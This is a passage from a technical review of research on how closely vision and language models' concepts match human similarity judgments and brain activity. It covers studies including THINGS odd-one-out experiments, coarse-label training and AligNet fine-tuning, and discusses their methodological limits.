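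The coefficient for image training is also uncertain. It is barely two standard errors from zero (standard error 0.052), and the survey included few models trained on images. Earlier evidence suggests the opposite. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 4,442 words. Both models matched people well on properties such as emotion but less well on sensory and motor properties. GPT-4 came closer to people on these than GPT-3.5 did, and its gains were associated with its additional training on images. The two models differ in many other ways, so this isn't strong evidence either. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) also found that concepts taken from language models diverged from human judgments on visual dimensions, where one would expect training on images to help.

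### Does instruction tuning change concepts or answers?

For a few models, the developers have released copies from several stages of training. The later copies start from the weights of the earlier ones, so comparing them comes closer to an experiment than comparing unrelated models. Studdiford and colleagues report these values of $R^2$:

| Model | Pretraining only | After instruction tuning | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks |
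|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.179 | 0.347 | 0.357 | 0.241 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.299 | 0.392 | 0.406 | 0.414 |
| Instella 3B | 0.241 | 0.293 | 0.374 | – |

The paper also gives figures for Llama 3.1 8B, but the score labelled as the base model's appears in the overall ranking as that of Tulu 3, which has already had further training, so the table omits Llama. In the other three models, instruction tuning and preference tuning both raised agreement. Reinforcement learning left the larger OLMo almost unchanged and undid much of the smaller one's gain. Two cases are too few to show which result is typical.

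The gains from instruction tuning may have little to do with concepts. Studdiford and colleagues questioned the models in words so that models and people would take similar tests. But a pretrained model mostly continues text, so it may answer questions badly even if its concepts are close to human ones. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.143 before instruction tuning and 0.460 after it. Tuning seems unlikely to have changed the model's concepts that much, and much of the improvement more likely came from learning to answer the questions. Testing the internal vectors of both versions would help separate the two explanations.

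The comparison with fastText fits this suspicion. FastText is an older and much smaller system that gives each word one fixed vector, and Studdiford and colleagues found that its vectors agreed notably well with the human layout. They used the vectors directly, so fastText didn't have to interpret a question. However, some open models agreed better with people than GPT-5.4 did, and GPT-5.4 can certainly interpret the question correctly. Once a model can answer properly, further gains in ability don't seem to guarantee closer agreement. Across the survey, agreement correlated at 0.74 with scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, but at only 0.36 with scores on a test of multi-step reasoning about stories.

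The main pattern also held for 213 emotion words, where the coefficient for instruction tuning was 0.235. Among the objects, models agreed more with people about concrete things and typical members of a category. They agreed less on words with several meanings, which may be partly due to the test. For the item "bow", people saw a photograph of the knot, but the models received only the word, which could also mean a weapon.

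Studdiford and colleagues also write that animals and food matched worse than furniture and containers. The vision study measured something different, which may explain why its results seem to contradict this. A vision model can easily group two animals together and leave out a hammer, while the language models were tested on whether they arranged animals relative to one another as people do. The ranking of categories is less secure than the other results. The sample had 31 foods but only 7 containers, and a rotation in 30 dimensions can fit a few points more easily than many. A caption in the paper also describes the plotted values as errors, which would reverse the ranking.

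### The dimensions behind the judgments

Two systems can give the same answers for different reasons. Suppose a person and a network are each asked to pick the odd one out from a lime, a lettuce and a hammer. Both pick the hammer, but the person groups the other two because they are food, and the network groups them because they are green. If the items are instead a lime, a green frog and a loaf of bread, the person will pick the frog and the network will pick the bread.

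In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences by comparing people's odd-one-out choices with those of VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. They computed the network's choices for 20 million triplets of photographs of the THINGS objects, then used the same method to fit dimensions to these choices and to 4.7 million human ones. This gave 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. Raters judged whether each dimension was mainly visual (such as "round" or "green"), mainly semantic (such as "food-related") or a mixture. Semantic dimensions dominated in people, while visual and mixed ones dominated in VGG-16. Four other vision networks showed the same bias. Some of VGG-16's dimensions looked human, but direct comparison showed that they only roughly approximated the human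 ones.

Models that learn from text seem to match the semantic side of human concepts better. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes how Du and colleagues collected odd-one-out choices from ChatGPT-3.5 and from Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also takes images, and fitted 66 dimensions to each model's choices. Many of the dimensions were easy to name. The resulting layouts agreed strongly with the human one, and also agreed with activity in brain regions that respond selectively to faces and places.

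However, the dimensions are easy to name partly because of the method. It allows no negative values and favours solutions in which each object has only a few properties, because this makes the dimensions easier to interpret. Some of the human dimensions are still odd mixtures. The labels for the 66 human dimensions in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) include "weapon-related or danger-related" and "tubular", but also "oriented or many things".

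Models can also agree with people on fairly fine visual properties. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, asked models that take both images and text to rate the similarity of every pair among 360 photographs of rocks. They turned the ratings into eight-dimensional layouts and aligned these with a human layout. For GPT-4o, the correlation with the human layout was about 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.86 for grain size, but only 0.32 for how red or green the rock was. For the red-green dimension, the correlation was 0.75 for Qwen2.5-VL 72B and 0.009 for an image classifier without language training.

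The layouts from GPT-4o and Llama 4 were also better than a layout built from human similarity ratings at predicting how people sorted rocks into categories. The human layout was noisy because most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings, while the models had rated every pair. The result therefore doesn't mean that the models' ratings reflect human perception better than people's own ratings do.

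### Similarity depends on context

All of these methods give each object a fixed position, but people's sense of similarity shifts with the situation, as when a wolf replaces the starfish beside the cat and the fox. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, built this shift into the calculation. Their model looks at a separate context image $c$ before it compares images $i$ and $j$:

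$$s_{ij\mid c}=\tilde x_i^{\top}A_c\,\tilde x_j.$$

Here $\tilde x_i$ and $\tilde x_j$ are adjusted versions of the network's vectors, and $A_c$ is a table of numbers, computed from the context image, that weights some directions more than others. In one example, the three images show a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A version of the model without context groups the two vehicles and picks the dog as the odd one out. When the context is a deer, both people and the context-sensitive model pick the canoe. Adding context improved odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15% across six vision networks, including three already fine-tuned on human similarity judgments.

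Much of this gain probably comes from how Born and colleagues constructed the task. In the original experiment, people saw a central image (the context) surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like it. Born and colleagues combined those two images with one that the person had passed over, which they counted as the odd one out. The correct answer is therefore the image that the person found less similar to the context, and a model without access to the context lacks the most important information. The study shows that a simple reweighting can make use of context, but it provides less evidence about how much context affects ordinary odd-one-out choices.

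### Comparisons with brain activity

Some researchers compare models with brain scans instead of human judgments. In the largest such survey, *Alignment between Brains and AI*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with scans of people looking at photographs. The scans were functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. Vision models received the photographs and language models received captions. Models with better benchmark scores had higher CKA scores with the brain scans, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models.

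The CKA scores themselves were low, below about 0.25 for language models and 0.1 for vision models. Gröger and colleagues showed that CKA can also rise by chance as a network gets wider. Better language models tend to be wider, so part of the correlation of 0.89 may reflect width. Recalculating it with shuffled captions would show how much.

Shen and colleagues also followed two families of models through training and found that agreement with the brain rose before performance did. They suggested that brain-like representations might be a necessary step towards ability. The version of *Alignment between Brains and AI* presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 calls them only an early correlate of learning. It relies on Granger tests, which check whether the past values of one quantity help to predict another. Such a test can be positive without any causal link. For example,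 a network might learn simple visual categories early and reasoning late, and only the categories might affect its agreement with the brain.

Brain scores also depend heavily on the measure. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) compared AlexNet, an early image classifier, with three visual pathways in the brain. With a linear map fitted from the network to brain activity, all three pathways gave similar scores, between 0.18 and 0.23. With a stricter measure that allows no such map, the score was still 0.187 for the ventral pathway, which is important for recognising objects, but fell to about 0.05 for the other two. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) found that a trained network and one with random weights sometimes predicted brain responses about equally well, though they captured different parts of the response. *Only Brains Align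 with Brains* (2026) points out that very different models often get similar brain scores and that researchers rarely test causes.

### Who did what to whom

Harder test items can reveal differences between models and people that a broad survey misses. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026), in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, scanned 30 people while they read 108 sentences. Many of the sentences used nearly the same words but had different meanings. In one, a cameraman brings equipment to a director, and in another, the director brings the cameraman to the equipment.

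Over all pairs of sentences, language models matched the brain no better than an average of word vectors, which ignores word order. Fodor and colleagues then looked only at the 918 pairs with similar words. They included two systems that explicitly mark the role of each participant in a sentence, and they collected similarity ratings from 502 other people.

| Source of similarities | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's ratings |
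|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Vectors from language models | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graphs of sentence meaning | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Word vectors grouped by role | 0.070 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4's ratings when asked directly | – | 0.838 |
| People's ratings | About 0 | – |

Fodor and colleagues conclude that language models don't combine words and structure as the brain does. This conclusion is hard to extend to human concepts in general, because people's own similarity ratings were almost unrelated to the brain data (last row). A model can therefore fail to match these scans and still agree with what people think the sentences mean. The language models' vectors matched the ratings nearly as well as the better of the two role-based systems did.

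GPT-4 did better still when the researchers asked it directly. A model can evidently use information about roles that has little effect on the overall distance between sentence vectors. In *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a likely source of this information in four smaller models. Some individual attention heads reliably tracked whether the same person was acting in two sentences, even though the overall similarity of the sentences' vectors didn't reflect it. Measuring whole vectors can therefore underestimate what a model has learned.

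### Removing the brain-like parts

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removing the brain-like parts of 17 language models damages their performance, as it should if those parts do the same work as the brain. The models had to complete abstract patterns, such as AAABAAA, where the next symbol is B. People had done the same task with icons while researchers recorded their brain waves and eye movements.

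Pinier and colleagues gave each attention head two scores. For the brain score, they used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare how the head distinguished eight patterns with how people's brain waves distinguished them. For the causal score, they scrambled the pattern in the model's prompt, inserted the head's output from an intact prompt, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. The average correlation between the two scores was 0.017, close to zero.

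The researchers then removed heads and compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing the same number at random. Removing the 12.5% of heads with the highest causal scores lowered accuracy by about 43 percentage points more than random removal did. For the most brain-like heads, the difference was at most about 13 points, reached only after removing nearly twice as many heads. The brain-like heads still contributed to accuracy, since removing them did more damage than random removal in 15 of the 17 models.

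One group of heads attended to the symbol that appeared only once, and their attention matched where people looked in all 17 models. Yet removing these heads did less damage on average than removing heads at random, so heads can match human gaze without being especially important to a model's performance. The match is also hard to interpret because the lone symbol is the answer in five of the eight patterns, and people may look at it either because it is rare or because they need it.

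The experiment used only eight patterns and one measure of brain activity, so other recordings might pick out more important heads. When researchers remove one group of heads, others may also compensate, which would hide the removed group's contribution. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a brain score as evidence that a model solves a problem the way people do.

### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

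In many of these comparisons, researchers adjust the model before scoring it. In a common method, linear probing, they multiply the network's vectors by a table of weights $W$, chosen so that the results predict human choices as well as possible. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that this substantially improves agreement with people, even on new images and other sets of human judgments. Researchers usually reason that a network may contain the right properties but give them the wrong importance.

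The adjustment can greatly change a model's similarities, though. For vectors with 1,000 numbers, $W$ contains a million weights. In the earlier example, stretching one coordinate changed the odd one out from the starfish to the cat, and a fitted $W$ can make such changes for thousands of objects at once. After fitting, two networks that began with quite different similarities may predict people's judgments equally well.

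Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether the best-scoring model is still the right one under these conditions. They used a model in place of the human participants so that they would know the right answer. They first fitted each of 20 vision models to 4.5 million human choices from THINGS. They then had one fitted model generate new odd-one-out choices, with enough randomness to make them as variable as people's. Finally, they fitted all 20 original models to these artificial choices from scratch and checked which one best predicted held-out choices. If the method works, the model that generated the choices should predict them best.

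With 4.2 million artificial choices for fitting, the method identified the right model less than 80% of the time. With 100,000, a more typical number for an experiment, it did so less than half the time. Picking at random would succeed 5% of the time, so the method has some value, but this test was easier than a real study, where none of the candidates is the human mind. When Avitan and Golan added ten more models, the success rate fell to about 70%.

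The errors were systematic. One version of CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, repeatedly predicted data generated by other models better than those models did. The models most often outpredicted on their own data were those whose similarities had changed most during the original fit to people. The choices they generated reflected the human data more than their original similarities, so a model that started closer to people could predict those choices better. Giving every model the same number of adjustable weights didn't solve the problem.

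Restricting the adjustment makes the models easier to tell apart, but they then predict human choices much less accurately. Avitan and Golan suggest choosing test images on which the models disagree, which would make each human answer more informative. They studied only odd-one-out choices, so the size of the problem for brain data is unknown.

This warning applies more to some results than to others. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured the effects of objective and network size without fitting $W$, and the Procrustes fit in the language model survey allows only rotation and uniform rescaling. The fit in the rock study was more flexible because it also rescaled each dimension separately. When Sanders and colleagues gave GPT-4o's layout two extra dimensions before aligning it with the human one, its correlation for red and green rose from 0.32 to 0.80. The colour information may already have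 been present, as they suggest, but extra dimensions also make a good fit easier to find.

### Why surveys can't identify causes

Even a perfect measure of agreement would leave the causes uncertain, because the possible causes tend to vary together, as in the comparisons between models. A regression can separate them only if the survey includes enough models with different combinations of these causes and the researchers know what those combinations are. Studdiford and colleagues couldn't include the composition of the training data, such as the balance of text and code, because developers had documented too little of it. If the makers of the best-tuned models also chose their pretraining text more carefully, the regression's estimate for instruction tuning could include some of the effect of the text.

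The same problem affects the finding that captions help vision models. The models that learned from captions had also seen far more varied photographs than those trained on ImageNet, so their advantage could come from the captions or from the photographs. Which explanation is right bears on whether a machine needs human language to acquire human concepts. To separate the two, researchers have to train networks that differ in only one respect, for instance by giving two networks the same photographs but only one of them captions, or by replacing detailed labels with coarse ones.

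## Experiments that change the training data or the objective

To find out what an ingredient of training does, researchers can train a network twice and change only that ingredient. Let $A(d,o,s)$ be the agreement with people that a network reaches after training on data $d$ with objective $o$, starting from random weights $s$. A survey compares $A(d_1,o_1,s_1)$ with $A(d_2,o_2,s_2)$, where everything can differ at once. An experiment on the objective measures

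$$A(d,o_1,s)-A(d,o_2,s)$$

and repeats this for several values of $s$, because two networks can also differ by luck. If the gap persists, only the change of objective can explain it.

Surveys have trouble separating the effects of different ingredients, such as training method and dataset size, because these often vary together. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) compared 86 pretrained networks with people and found that the size of the training set was a core determinant of agreement. But *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, a 2026 survey, reaches no firm conclusion about training method, because method and dataset size were strongly correlated among its models. It also found that transformers had an apparent advantage over convolutional networks, an older design for images, but the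 advantage vanished when the comparison included only recent designs.

An experiment gives a more reliable answer to a narrower question, because its result might not hold beyond the data and design that the researchers kept fixed. Retraining is also expensive, so most of the evidence comes from vision networks of modest size.

### From a thousand classes to eight

ImageNet's 1,000 categories include many breeds of dog, so a network trained on them must learn to tell the breeds apart. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (Mehta and Bonner, 2026) tested whether a network needs such fine distinctions to develop human-like similarities.

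They needed broader classes for the same photographs, and they obtained them from networks that already existed. They passed about 1.26 million ImageNet photographs through a source network, such as CLIP, and found the principal components of its vectors. The first principal component is the direction along which the vectors vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to those before it. Mehta and Bonner cut the collection in half at the median of each component. If $x_i$ is the vector for photograph $i$, $\mu$ the average vector, $v_j$ the $j$th component and $m_j$ the median position along it, the photograph receives the label

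$$b_{ij}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } (x_i-\mu)\cdot v_j>m_j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Combining the first $n$ labels gives $2^n$ classes. With CLIP as the source, the first cut separates natural objects from manufactured ones, and the second separates large cats from fruit on branches. Three cuts give eight classes, each with between 94,000 and 221,000 photographs.

Mehta and Bonner then trained hundreds of new networks from random weights on 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 of these classes, or on the original 1,000. The source network supplied only labels. In the main design, which resembled AlexNet, they kept the photographs and training procedure the same and changed only the labels and the number of outputs. They trained three networks for each condition.

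Mehta and Bonner measured agreement with people by applying RSA to the 66 dimensions fitted to the THINGS choices. They picked each network's best layer on one set of objects and scored it on another. In a comparison over 380 objects, a network trained on eight CLIP-derived classes scored 0.576, while one trained on 1,000 classes scored 0.392. The eight-class network also agreed better with people on 82% of individual objects. Broad classes also had an advantage in three newer designs, but for these they trained only one network per condition. They scored one of these designs, a vision transformer, after 20 of its 90 scheduled passes through the data, which may have disadvantaged the harder 1,000-class task.

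The networks trained on broad classes scored higher than every pretrained network compared, including CLIP and DINOv3, a large network that learned from unlabelled photographs. This is the paper's most striking result, but not its best supported. Mehta and Bonner did not test whether the difference was statistically significant, and CLIP and DINOv3 differ from the new networks in data, size and objective. The comparison also uses every network's vectors unchanged, without the linear probing that might raise CLIP's score.

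Results from brain scans suggest that how a network weights its features matters. Without any fitting, networks trained on as few as eight broad classes matched or exceeded the 1,000-class network's agreement with high-level visual areas in people and macaques. When Mehta and Bonner fitted weights to predict the human scans, the broadly trained networks no longer did better than the 1,000-class network. They approached its level at eight classes and reached it at 32. Cutting the 1,000-class representation down to its leading components did not reproduce the better match, so broad training doesn't simply discard detail from that representation.

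Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that very different vision networks share a set of dimensions, and that fewer than ten of these account for most of a network's similarity to the brain. This is one reason why so little supervision might be enough to do well in the brain comparisons.

### Why broad classes might help

The usual training objective doesn't account for how classes relate to one another. For a photograph of a husky, the penalty is the same whether a classifier gives 10% probability to "malamute" or to "truck". Mehta and Bonner also used label smoothing, which sets a small target probability for each wrong class. With 1,000 classes and their setting of 0.1, the malamute and the truck each have a target of 0.0001. Once a network can tell the two dogs apart, the objective doesn't reward it for keeping their representations close. With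 eight broad classes, the husky and the malamute probably share a label, so the objective rewards grouping them. Smoothing was the same in all conditions, but it may have widened the gap.

Standard classifiers have trouble with broad relations. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared existing models' choices on triplets with people's. On triplets from very different categories, one of the image classifiers agreed with people 36% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. On triplets that required finding a category's boundary, image classifiers and models trained to match images with captions agreed with people 82% to 94% of the time, while a model trained to write captions agreed 70% of the time.

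The score of 0.576 may therefore reflect mostly broad agreement. Imagine a network that does nothing except sort objects into eight equal classes, with a distance of 0 between objects in the same class and 1 between objects in different classes. About one pair in eight falls within a class. If people found every such pair more similar than every pair from different classes, the network's RSA score would be about

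$$\sqrt{3\times\tfrac{1}{8}\times\tfrac{7}{8}}\approx 0.57.$$

This is a best case, because no eight classes would fit human judgments this well. Its closeness to the measured score is a coincidence. Still, a network could reach 0.57 without agreeing with people about any distinction within a class or about which classes are closest. The result for individual objects doesn't rule this out, because Mehta and Bonner compared each object with all the others, most of which belong to different categories. They accept that human vision needs much finer distinctions than eight classes can teach. Scores calculated only within categories would show whether broad training improves or worsens the finer relations.

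### Whether the labels already contain human concepts

CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, so its broadest divisions may already be human ones. If so, the new networks might have learned human concepts from their labels. Mehta and Bonner repeated the experiment with several other sources, but human knowledge could have entered each of them in a different way.

| Source of the broad classes | Possible route for human knowledge | Agreement with THINGS, compared with 1,000 classes |
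|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Captions | Higher for 2 to 64 classes |
| AlexNet or a vision transformer | ImageNet's category labels | Higher for 2 to 64 classes |
| DINOv3 | Choice of photographs | Higher for 8 to 64 classes |
| WordNet, a dictionary of English organised as a hierarchy | Lexicographers' decisions | Higher from 10 classes |
| Three handmade distinctions | Direct choice of the categories | Similar benefit |

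DINOv3 best answers the objection because it learned without captions or category labels. Its versions with eight or more classes reliably beat the 1,000-class network, but its two- and four-class versions did not. People took and selected the photographs DINOv3 learned from, so the test removes human language from its training but not the influence of human interests.

The handmade categories address a different concern, that the effect depends on some peculiarity of pretrained networks. Mehta and Bonner divided ImageNet's categories into natural and manufactured, small and large, and indoor and outdoor. A language model made the initial assignments, which the researchers corrected. These labels have more obvious human structure than CLIP's, so they can't show that the effect occurs without it.

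Human input alone can't explain the advantage either, because the 1,000 original labels came from people too. Those labels carry more information about each photograph, up to about 10 bits compared with 3 bits for eight classes, but only the broad labels indicate which categories belong together. The experiments don't establish how much of this grouping a system could discover without people.

Classes based on raw pixels gave much worse results. Mehta and Bonner shrank each photograph to 64 by 64 pixels and divided the collection into classes along the principal components of the colour values, which mainly capture brightness and simple layout. Networks trained on these classes agreed less with high-level visual areas than a network with random weights did. A small number of broad classes therefore helps only if the classes group photographs by something closer to their content than raw pixel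 values.

The choice of category also mattered in a smaller experiment, *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, which fine-tuned an ImageNet classifier to treat objects that look like animals either as animals or as ordinary objects. In a high-level visual area, the network trained to treat them as animals had a correlation of 0.18 with people's brain activity, compared with 0.11 for the network trained to treat them as objects and 0.08 for the original.

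Mehta and Bonner also trained networks on only ten photographs from each ImageNet category, about 1% of the training set. Those trained on broad classes still matched human similarity judgments better than the 1,000-class network trained on all the photographs. However, the labels came from source networks trained on far more photographs and passed on part of what those networks had learned, so the result doesn't show that human-like vision needs very little data.

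### Training on one child's experience

Changing the training data can show whether a network needs the enormous datasets that most models learn from. *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* points out that children learn a language from millions of words, while machines learn from billions or even trillions.

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head and transcripts of the speech the child heard. According to Scientific American, one part of the network encoded images and another encoded text, both into the same space. The network could learn a word by associating it with what was in view when someone said it. The researchers did not mark objects in the video or label which words were nouns.

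The network learned to match many words to the things they refer to, and it could apply some of them to new examples. Its visual and verbal representations also aligned with each other. However, Mao notes in an article for the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics that the network struggled to name objects in unfamiliar settings. Its concept of an object may have included some of the setting in which it had seen that object, whereas a person who knows a ball only from the living room will still recognise one on a beach.

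Because one child could be unusual, Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, trained separate networks on recordings from several children, using automatic transcripts and a range of network designs. Networks with different designs learned to match words to objects from each child's data, though what they learned differed from child to child.

These studies show that a small amount of ordinary experience is enough to learn some words. They also bear on the worry that models agree only because they all learn from the same internet, because none of this video came from the web. But people still strongly influenced the training data. The child chose where to look, adults chose what to name, and their words already divided the scene into human categories. The tests also measured only a match in membership, meaning whether the networks applied words to the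 right things. A network could pass them all and still group a ball with an orange when a child would group it with a bat.

### Categories chosen to suit people

Ecoset is another set of natural photographs, whose designers chose categories that matter to people in everyday life, whereas ImageNet has long lists of breeds. If networks differ from people because they learn the wrong categories from ImageNet, training on Ecoset should reduce the difference.

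Training on Ecoset seems not to help much. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested Ecoset models for comparison with AligNet, their method of fine-tuning vision models on simulated human similarity judgments. The Ecoset models had severe difficulty matching people's choices on triplets at different levels of abstraction.

Despite the apparent conflict, this result could fit with the benefit that Mehta and Bonner found for broad categories if networks lack the relations between categories more than they lack the right categories. Ecoset still has hundreds of categories, and its labels don't show which ones go together. This explanation is tentative because the studies used different tests and different networks. A direct test would be to train the same network on Ecoset's photographs, once with the original labels and once with a few broad groups.

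### Colour and space from text alone

Text-only language models are trained without images, so they can show whether a system needs to see to acquire perceptual structure. A system can apparently learn roughly how colours relate to each other without seeing them, judging by the layouts that Huh and colleagues derived from language models. Text contains some of this information because people use "crimson" and "scarlet" in similar contexts. Text could similarly convey a rough map of where cities are, since people mention neighbouring cities together more often than distant ones.

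The overlap may extend beyond single properties. Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) reported in *High-level visual representations in the human brain* that the brain's high-level visual representations are aligned with those of large language models.

Nearly all the training text comes from people who can see, and their choice of words already reflects how colours look to them, so these results don't show that language models arrive at perceptual structure without human help. Text also seems to convey some properties better than others, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people less well on sensory and motor properties than on emotion. A controlled experiment would remove the passages that compare or describe colours, retrain the model on the rest, and measure how much of the layout remains.

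### Separating data from objective

Two larger comparisons of vision models seem to conflict on whether training data or the objective matters more. Conwell and colleagues (2024), as cited in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik and colleagues, 2024), found that training data was a key driver of similarity between models, possibly more important than design or objective. In Ciernik and colleagues' own results, the objective mattered more.

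The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Ciernik and colleagues tested whether similarities between models carry over from one set of images to another. For example, if models A and B are more similar than A and C on photographs of flowers, the similarity is consistent if A and B are also the closer pair on satellite images. Across 64 vision models and 23 image sets, the average correlation between the similarities on one set and those on another was 0.756. Of the three types of model compared by training objective, self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels or captions, had the most consistent similarities, and classifiers had the least consistent.

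Objective and data also vary together in this sample. Only models trained on captions used the largest datasets, and none of these models trained on ImageNet alone. Data is a less likely explanation for the other two groups, because 16 of the 20 self-supervised models and 21 of the 30 classifiers trained on the same standard ImageNet collection. Ciernik and colleagues repeated the analysis with six reference models, covering three objectives in each of two network designs. The pattern persisted, so network design is an unlikely cause. But the reference models trained on captions still used different data from the others, so the analysis can't separate the effect of the captions from the effect of the photographs paired with them.

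To isolate the effect of training data, Ciernik and colleagues took four network designs that other researchers had trained separately on ImageNet and on Places365, a collection of scenes. The networks trained on scenes had more consistent similarities with one another than those trained on ImageNet did. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that narrower data may allow fewer solutions. However, the task changed along with the images, because networks trained on Places365 learn to label scenes such as kitchens and forests instead of objects. Consistency between models also doesn't guarantee agreement with people.

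### Established causes in vision, open questions in language

For vision, changing the objective can change how closely a network matches people. With the photographs and the network fixed, Mehta and Bonner found that broader classes improved agreement with people on similarity in four designs. The evidence on data is less direct. The child-video studies show that a network can learn some human words from little experience, but they don't measure how its similarities would change with other data. The scene experiment changes the data but compares networks only with one another. No experiment here trains two networks on the same photographs and adds captions for only one, so the reason for CLIP's advantage over ImageNet classifiers is still unclear.

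None of these experiments retrains a large language model. The closest equivalent compares models before and after instruction tuning, but much of the gain in alignment there may come from learning to answer questions. Mehta and Bonner suggest training a language model to predict the broad category of the next word instead of the word itself. In ordinary training, "sofa" and "couch" compete for probability, much as two dog breeds do in an image classifier. But the two words also appear in many of the same contexts, which favors similar representations in a language model, and an image classifier's labels have no such shared contexts. Broader categories might therefore help language models less than they help vision models, or not at all.

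## Training on human judgments and preferences

People influence most of the networks described so far only indirectly, by taking the photographs, writing the captions or choosing the labels. Developers can also train networks directly on human judgments, which gives a clearer test of whether human input changes a model's concepts.

Some of these judgments are about concepts. When someone picks the starfish as the odd one out from a fox, a cat and a starfish, we learn that they find the fox and the cat alike, but not what they would do with either. Other judgments are about behaviour. If the mushroom assistant offers two soup recipes, one with the poisonous mushrooms and one without, and a rater picks the second, the choice gives information about the role of "poisonous" in behaviour, which a similarity judgment can't. But it doesn't show whether the rater noticed the danger or just wanted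 a shorter recipe, and raters sometimes reward answers that only look right.

Training on human similarity judgments can adjust a network's vectors until the distances between them match those judgments, whereas preference tuning scores only the model's finished answers.

### How AligNet works

Lampinen and Greff explain that fine-tuning a vision model directly on the THINGS judgments fails because the judgments cover too few images. A powerful model overfits to those images and forgets many of its earlier skills. AligNet, which Muttenthaler and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, avoids this problem by fitting one model to the human judgments and using that model to generate judgments about a million other images.

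The fitted model, called the teacher, is SigLIP-So400m, a large network trained on images and captions. Muttenthaler and colleagues left its weights alone and added a linear adjustment, $x'=Wx+b$, to its vectors. For three images $i$, $j$ and $k$, the adjusted model gives the pair $i,j$ the following probability of being the most alike:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{\exp(x'_i\cdot x'_j)}{\exp(x'_i\cdot x'_j)+\exp(x'_i\cdot x'_k)+\exp(x'_j\cdot x'_k)}.$$

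They chose $W$ and $b$ to bring these probabilities close to human ones. A single person's choice doesn't show how close the decision was, so they first used a separate statistical model to estimate how people's choices would split on each triplet, for example 70%, 20% and 10%. They also penalised any $W$ that did more than rescale all directions equally, to preserve the network's existing information about close neighbours. The adjustment raised the teacher's odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%.

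They then ran about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs through the teacher and sorted the resulting vectors into 500 clusters. They drew ten million triplets from these clusters, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, they recorded the teacher's three probabilities and collected no human judgments.

Finally, they fine-tuned other vision models, the students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. If $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for triplet $t$, and $\theta_0$ holds the student's original weights, the training minimises

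$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{t=1}^{B}D[p_t\,\|\,q_t]+\lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2,$$

where $B$ is the number of triplets in a batch and $D$ is the KL divergence. The second term discourages the student from moving far from its original weights. Unlike the teacher, the student can change at every layer. The students included image classifiers, a model that writes captions, and the DINO models, which learned from photographs without labels.

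### Agreement before and after

To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people, at three levels of abstraction. Some triplets had images from three very different categories, some had two images from one category and one from another, and some had all three from a single category. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which a model chose the same image as most people. ViT-B is a standard image classifier. For the unadjusted teacher column, the team repeated the transfer without first fitting the teacher to human judgments, as a control.

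| Triplets | Model | Original | After learning from the unadjusted teacher | After AligNet | Human reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | ViT-B | 36.1 | 56.2 | 67.7 | 61.9 |
| Three different categories | DINOv2 | 57.4 | 49.4 | 68.6 | 61.9 |
| One category | ViT-B | 46.0 | 57.0 | 60.0 | 65.9 |
| One category | DINOv2 | 57.7 | 55.3 | 62.2 | 65.9 |
| Two from one category, one from another | ViT-B | 88.7 | 91.7 | 94.0 | 89.2 |
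| Two from one category, one from another | DINOv2 | 89.7 | 88.5 | 93.5 | 89.2 |

The largest gains were on the broadest comparisons, but human judgments were responsible for only part of them. ViT-B gained about 32 points there, and about 20 of those came from copying the unadjusted teacher, SigLIP, which already represented broad categories better. DINOv2 got worse when it copied the unadjusted teacher. Across all seven students, fitting the teacher to human judgments added between 8 and 19 points on the broadest triplets, but at most 7 on triplets from a single category. This is good evidence that the fitting caused these gains, because only the fitting step differs. The smaller effect within categories is unsurprising, since THINGS has one photograph per object and so provides little information about how two lizards or two chairs compare.

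Before AligNet, ViT-B's representations of lizards were close to those of certain plants and fruits. Afterwards, they were closer to those of other animals and farther from those of unrelated things. More generally, representations of images from the same broad category moved closer together, and those from different categories moved apart. The students also became much more similar to one another, as expected when they all copy one teacher.

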